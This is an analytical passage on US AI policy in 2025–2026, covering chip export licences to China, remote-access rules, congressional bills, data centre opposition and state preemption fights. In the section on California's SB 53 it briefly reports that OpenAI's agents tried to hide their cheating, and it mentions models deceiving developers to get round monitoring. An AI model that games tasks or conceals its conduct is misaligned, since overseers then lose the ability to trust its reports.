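Mast used his powers as a committee chairman to publish the licence records on 19 November 2026. They show requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)).

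Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, some of the case-by-case reviews may not have been very thorough.

The records do not confirm any deliveries, because the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). On 14 July, Kessler told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement included Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

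By then Chinese officials were the main obstacle to H200 sales. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that in August they let in a limited number of H200s, case by case, and that most of the chips Washington allowed each buyer had to stay outside mainland China. A month later, Chinese customs was still blocking H200s that Washington had licensed, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*. For much of the year, Beijing restricted China's supply of H200s more tightly than Washington did.

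The most likely reason is that Beijing wants its own chipmakers to have customers. This is a serious problem for Lutnick's argument. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough for sellers to seek permission to sell 3.4 million, so they were in a sense dependent, but their government could overrule them.

Nvidia did sell some licensed chips to China. In its third quarter, which ended in late October, it sold $2.4 billion worth from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9% of the number BIS had approved. Either more arrived in September than Stan thought, or most came in October. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave investors a forecast that included no such sales, and the company is no longer shipping the chips to China (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips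 to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

### Closing the back door

The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a strict new rule on third countries and rented computing power. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

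The rule also requires a licence if a seller knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as a single unit are counted together, and a centre that takes on Chinese customers later also comes under the rule. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

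A company could get round the limit by renting from several unconnected centres and staying under 760 chips at each. This would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would matter much less for running a finished model, since each centre can answer different users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes both theories of how to win the race. In the same sentence, officials promise to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from being exploited. The announcement also attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule and suggests that Treasury Secretary Bessent had a large part in it.

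A scandal may have been the immediate cause of the Commerce Department's rule. Jensen Huang stepped down as head of Nvidia days earlier after reports about his personal relationships, including one with an executive of Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule also formally repealed Biden's Diffusion Rule, 18 months after Trump's officials had promised a replacement. It is narrower than Biden's rule but returns to his idea that computing power in other countries can help China.

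### Have the controls worked?

Chan told Congress that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power hard to get. Chinese labs have still stayed close behind American ones, which he attributes to efficient models, smuggling, chips rented abroad, distillation and other factors. The gap of about eight months is hard to interpret because nobody knows how wide it would be without the controls. Chhabra thinks the right question is how wide it would be, but his testimony does not give an estimate.

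Smuggling is hard to measure. The executive at Megaspeed reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. A fifth of them would be worth as much as all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the third quarter. Mast's committee also says that Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts. Both claims are still allegations.

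The controls also gave Beijing a stronger reason to build up its own chip industry. Beijing has had that ambition since at least 2014, so some of the recent growth would have happened anyway, but Chan thinks American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". In 2026 Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips.

Factories are the main limit on China's production of advanced chips. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so its manufacturers pass each wafer through older machines several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. They still hope to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, though Chan says commercial use is probably years away.

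Beijing gave up a lot of computing power to protect these companies. By the manufacturers' published figures, an H200 has about twice the processing power of Huawei's new chip. If all the chips BIS approved had been H200s and had reached China, they would have provided more than twice the computing power of Huawei's planned output for the year. Chan expects the controls to slow China for now but not to stop it in the long run. That makes the controls more valuable to someone who thinks the next two years will decide the race than to someone who expects it to last for decades.

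### Can Congress stop the president from selling?

The licences angered members of both parties, and several bills would reduce the president's freedom to approve such sales.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it had got by 9 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (Mast) | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries | Approved in committee in January, 42–2; in the defence bill |
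| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where certain chips are | Approved in committee; in the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines | In the defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act (Senator Jim Banks) | Give American buyers first refusal before chips go to countries under a US arms embargo | Passed the Senate in 2025 inside a defence bill, 77–20, but negotiators removed it |

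Negotiators put the first three into the compromise defence bill published on 8 December. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)). Attaching the controls to a defence bill makes them difficult to veto. Trump vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

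Mast's act would probably have done more to inform Congress than to change what the administration did. Members would have heard about large sales to Tencent and Alibaba beforehand instead of reading about them six months later. But if the review works as it does for arms sales, blocking a sale would take a resolution that the president could veto, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way.

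Senator Jim Banks said in June 2026 that he hoped the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China, according to his office. His bill is milder, because it would block exports only while American companies want the chips. Once they had enough, sellers could ship the rest to China under licence.

### Building at home

If computing power decides the race, the United States also needs data centres for the chips it keeps. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. By late November 2026 developers still did not have the faster federal process they had hoped for and faced rules "more fractured than ever", according to *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026). A president has limited power to change this, because counties and towns decide how people may use most land,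 and state regulators and utilities have a large say over power connections.

China's clearest advantage in resources is electricity. Chhabra told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Much of that was solar and wind, which produce well below their full capacity most of the time, so the gap in actual generation is smaller. China also has 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs at peak demand, compared with about 15% on American regional grids, so it can connect a very large data centre without much trouble.

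American companies are building data centres anyway. Chan testified that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That is far more than Alibaba plans to spend. So far, private spending has done more to keep the United States ahead in computing power than anything the government has done for data centres.

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes national safeguards. A halt would be easier to enforce than his proposed ban on superintelligence, because checking whether a company is building a data centre doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Existing centres could keep running, so AI research would slow rather than stop.

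Sanders's halt could also increase chip exports. American companies with nowhere to put new chips would order fewer of them, and Nvidia would look for customers elsewhere. Under Banks's bill, weaker American demand would remove the reason for refusing a sale to China. To slow AI everywhere, the halt would therefore need strict export controls alongside it.

Congress has not passed the halt, but many communities are imposing their own limits. In November 2026, voters approved 46 of 47 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. People usually organise such votes where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample of American towns. Even so, organised opponents often lose, and these results suggest that data centres are unpopular well beyond a core of activists. Voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, water or noise rather than superintelligence or China.

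The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so developers can build elsewhere for now. That would be harder if the measures spread to the places with the best power connections. Republicans in Congress, who are keener on data centres than Democrats are, may increasingly have to choose between winning the AI race with China and pleasing constituents who live near data centres.

The table compares what five politicians have said about AI with what they have done about chips and data centres.

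| Politician | Statement | Action on computing power | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Allowed H200 sales to China for a 25% share; ordered faster permits for data centres | On data centres, yes; on chips, only if selling them helps America win |
| Scott Bessent | "Nothing else would matter" if China won | His department helped to write the rule on renting chips abroad | Yes, though he belongs to the administration that licensed almost 880,000 chips for China |
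| Brian Mast | "I would not sell a fighter jet to China" | Wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act; published the licence records | Yes |
| Jim Banks | The United States should "never send" AI chips to China | Wrote the GAIN AI Act, which would still allow some exports | Partly |
| Bernie Sanders | "I would rather be safe than sorry" | Proposed a halt to new AI data centres | Yes |

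## Has US policy on regulation matched the talk of risk and race?

Towns can reject data centres, and states can pass their own AI laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back. It has been much less keen to write federal rules. As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation requires developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report incidents or wait before releasing them.

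AI companies had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the size at which the Sanders-Casar pause would begin, and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending a reporting duty that had probably taken the companies very little time.

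### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can go further and forbid states to regulate a subject at all. When it preempts state laws in this way, it usually replaces them with a national rule, but it doesn't have to. A moratorium blocks state laws for some years and may do so without replacing them.

Congress can get much the same result by offering grants only to states that don't regulate a subject, though a state can refuse the grant and keep its law. A president acting alone has less power, because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs legal grounds.

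Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can consistently support federal preemption of state laws, because a federal testing law that replaced a weaker state one would make people safer. A moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them should worry them much more.

### From race talk to a clause in a tax bill

Ted Cruz suggested a pause on state AI laws in May 2025, the same month he told the heads of AI companies that the leading country would shape the century. The House included one in Trump's "big, beautiful" tax bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The ban would have covered new laws on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits. The R Street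 Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that states could still have applied a general law, such as one against deceptive advertising, if it treated AI like everything else.

*Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the clause vital for national security. An analyst from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the argument in more detail to a House subcommittee. He said that American companies were caught between a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules, and that this undercut the effort to stay ahead of China.

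The Sacramento Effect is the best argument for preemption. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. States had done less by then than this argument suggests. The subcommittee counted over 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, but most state bills fail, and few of these concerned frontier models. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, judged that states had generally been restrained because they compete with one another for investment.

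The clause also covered far more than the race argument could justify. Staying ahead of China depends largely on a few companies that train frontier models, but a Senate Commerce Committee memo lists some of the laws that states would have had to stop enforcing, including civil remedies for AI-generated sexual images and limits on deepfakes in political advertising. Letting people sue over fake sexual images seems unlikely to help China.

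The bill passed the House by 215 votes to 214. Less than two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner, she wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" over the coming decade. Because the margin was one vote, her not knowing about the clause may have decided whether the House passed the bill. Another Republican, Mike Flood of Nebraska, told a town hall that he had missed a section about judges, according to a news story on Representative Ted Lieu's website, *After muscling their bill through House some Republicans have regrets*.

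### How the moratorium lost 99 to 1

The Senate took up the tax bill under reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. An outright ban on state AI laws would have been hard to defend under that rule, so Republican senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. A state that kept enforcing its AI laws could lose its grant.

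The change helped with the Byrd rule but lost votes. Some Republicans already thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and now they also worried about internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell's staff, in a release about her part in the fight, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). In a letter quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, the attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to stop the states from regulating AI "while Congress fails to act in this area".

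Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that David Sacks and Michael Kratsios at the White House supported the pause, as did Microsoft and Meta, for which it was a top priority.

The most important senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long fought technology companies over children's safety and musicians' rights. She first objected to the clause, then agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws, and then dropped the deal. She said the new wording could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states from making theirs (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

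Cruz withdrew the compromise and listed those who he said "hated the moratorium", starting with China and including California governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* notes that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed it. Cruz had first argued that state laws would help China, and was now implying that people who defended those laws were on China's side.

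Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the result showed that Congress would not sell out children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

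The lopsided result exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike his own clause because he had lost once Blackburn withdrew her support, and he had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican defections were enough to defeat the clause. Senators' actual views may well have been split close to evenly. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium could not pass, but almost no evidence of what any one senator thinks of state AI laws.

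### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders in the House tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The final text did not include it.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told advisers to draft a uniform federal framework for Congress. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous, although the Senate had rejected a very similar threat five months earlier.

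The order does not override any state law by itself. To win in court, the government would have to show that a state law conflicts with a federal one or interferes too much with trade between states. The first is difficult to show because Congress has passed little AI legislation. The second argument has had mixed success. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those pigs lived in other states.

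### What would replace the state laws?

The attempts at a federal framework in 2026 differ mostly in what they would put in place of state rules.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House framework, March | Most laws aimed at AI, but not general, child-safety, consumer or fraud laws | A national policy with no new regulator |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Blackburn's draft of March | Laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most laws on digital replicas of people | Safety protocols, incident reports and federal evaluation before release |
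| Bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June | Laws on AI development, for three years | Published safety frameworks and twice-yearly audits |
| Talks between Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September | Laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons | A duty to design against catastrophe, and a federal power to block a release |

The administration defends its own framework by arguing that a "fragmented patchwork" would hinder "national competitiveness", as quoted in Steptoe's *White House releases national AI policy framework*.

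Senator Marsha Blackburn made the same appeal in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that one federal rulebook would "ensure America triumphs over foreign adversaries in the global race for AI dominance". The draft bill's title is an acronym for a phrase ending in "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry".

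The bill would regulate the industry more tightly than almost anything else a Republican has proposed. An earlier summary from her office, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes a version of the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme. Developers would also owe users a duty of care, and the attorney general, the states and private citizens could all sue them over defective products. The draft declares that copying protected works to train a model is not fair use. Trump had said in 2025 that companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from because China doesn't, so the bill named after him contains a rule that he thinks would lose the race. The National Law Review says the bill's most striking feature is the gap between its deregulatory purpose and its "regulatory density".

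Blackburn's position on state AI laws has changed less than it seems. She said in July 2025 that federal protections had to come first, and her draft includes the children's safety law she was asking for. But she now praises an order that targets state laws before Congress has passed any of those protections, which is harder to reconcile with her reason for killing the moratorium. She was running for governor of Tennessee when she released the draft, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

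House Democrats answered the push for preemption with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect the states' right to regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 4 June Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page plan, which House Democrats rejected within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. By September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was citing Trahan's work as proof that his party was acting on AI.

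### September 2026

The most serious negotiation involved Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reports the terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on those risks. This would preempt far less state law than Cruz wanted in 2025, and it would come with a federal rule.

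Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, said real legislation would send the most powerful models to the national laboratories for testing. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

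That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

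Cruz objected that the board would have too much power, and said he wanted a role for independent judges. He said any federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and again described AI as a race with China. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That is a fair complaint about an unnumbered bill that had not been through a committee. It also applies to the moratorium, which at least one member voted for without knowing it was there.

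### The state laws that do bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is the main American law that applies to frontier developers as such. Newsom signed it in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate dropped the moratorium that would have made it unenforceable. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties for those that earn over $500 million a year. Those large developers must:

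- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and then follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of those assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger;
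- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for a firm at the law's revenue threshold.

SB 53 requires companies to tell the public what they are doing, but it does not require their models to pass a test. Each company writes its own framework, and a California prosecutor can punish it for breaking its promises, which makes the law stronger than the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. The law does not slow companies down much, so it is weak support for the claim that state rules are making America lose the AI race.

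SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and nothing suggests that the break-in at Hugging Face did. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their cheating, but it is debatable whether the law required the company to report what they did.

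Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated New York's RAISE Act down to something close to California's law, then signed it about a week after Trump's order. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

In 2026 Newsom also signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 requires California to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires a kill switch, which Newsom rejected in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, as LaCasse notes.

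Federal officials still have general powers, such as fraud law and export controls, but Trump's June order lets companies decline its review of new models. The terms of that voluntary framework were still secret in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court.

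### Do the people who warn of catastrophe vote that way?

As of early December 2026, neither chamber seems to have held a recorded vote on a bill to regulate frontier developers, which limits any comparison of members' statements with their votes. The closest is the House vote in May 2025 on the tax bill that contained the moratorium. Nathaniel Moran, who later co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, and Eli Crane, who asked whether people were engineering their own destruction, voted for the bill. Lieu, Greg Casar and Maxwell Frost voted against it.

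These votes are poor evidence of members' views on AI. Almost every Republican voted for the bill and every Democrat who voted opposed it, mainly because of its changes to taxes and Medicaid. Moran and Crane voted more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face and could reasonably say they have learned something since. Like Greene, they may also not have noticed the clause.

Josh Hawley's record is more consistent. He co-wrote a bill in 2025 to make AI testing mandatory, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, and argued in The Washington Post that month for compulsory tests before release. His bill has not advanced, although his party has controlled the Senate throughout.

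Cruz's position is the hardest to determine. He says he shares the concerns about safety, and the bill he was negotiating would let the government block a model's release, which neither Biden's order nor SB 53 does. But Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The cancellation came within weeks of the news about Hugging Face. He then blocked the only bill anyone brought to the Senate floor that September day.

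Most of this has innocent explanations. The bills differ, so two people who both want testing can oppose each other's plans in good faith. Trahan wants safety work in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", while Cruz thinks Warner would give that department too much power. Time was also short, since the House had one week in session between mid-September and the election and the Senate had three. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he did not see a solution that was "going to have a vote", and pointed to other priorities.

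Leaders also decide which bills reach the floor. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards. He had just said that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China", though he had been willing to back a moratorium on state AI laws. A Republican who disagreed with him had few ways to force a vote. In the Senate, even if all 42 members of the next Congress whom Amram counts as taking catastrophe seriously agreed on one bill, they would be 18 short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

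The less flattering explanation is that many members fear catastrophe less than they say, or fear other things more. Republican senators told reporters in mid-September that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch, although several had been calling for guardrails, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Members' positions on preemption show their priorities better than their speeches do. Members who think AI might kill millions of people should accept federal testing even if Republicans have to let state laws survive or Democrats have to give some of them up. By that standard, members of both parties have put the dispute over who regulates AI ahead of getting it regulated.

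Democrats will soon be less able to say that they don't set the agenda, because they take control of Congress in January 2027. Before the election, House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it. Lieu and Bill Foster are leading the push, but LaCasse points out that Democrats whose own committees already handle AI may be hard to win over. Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.
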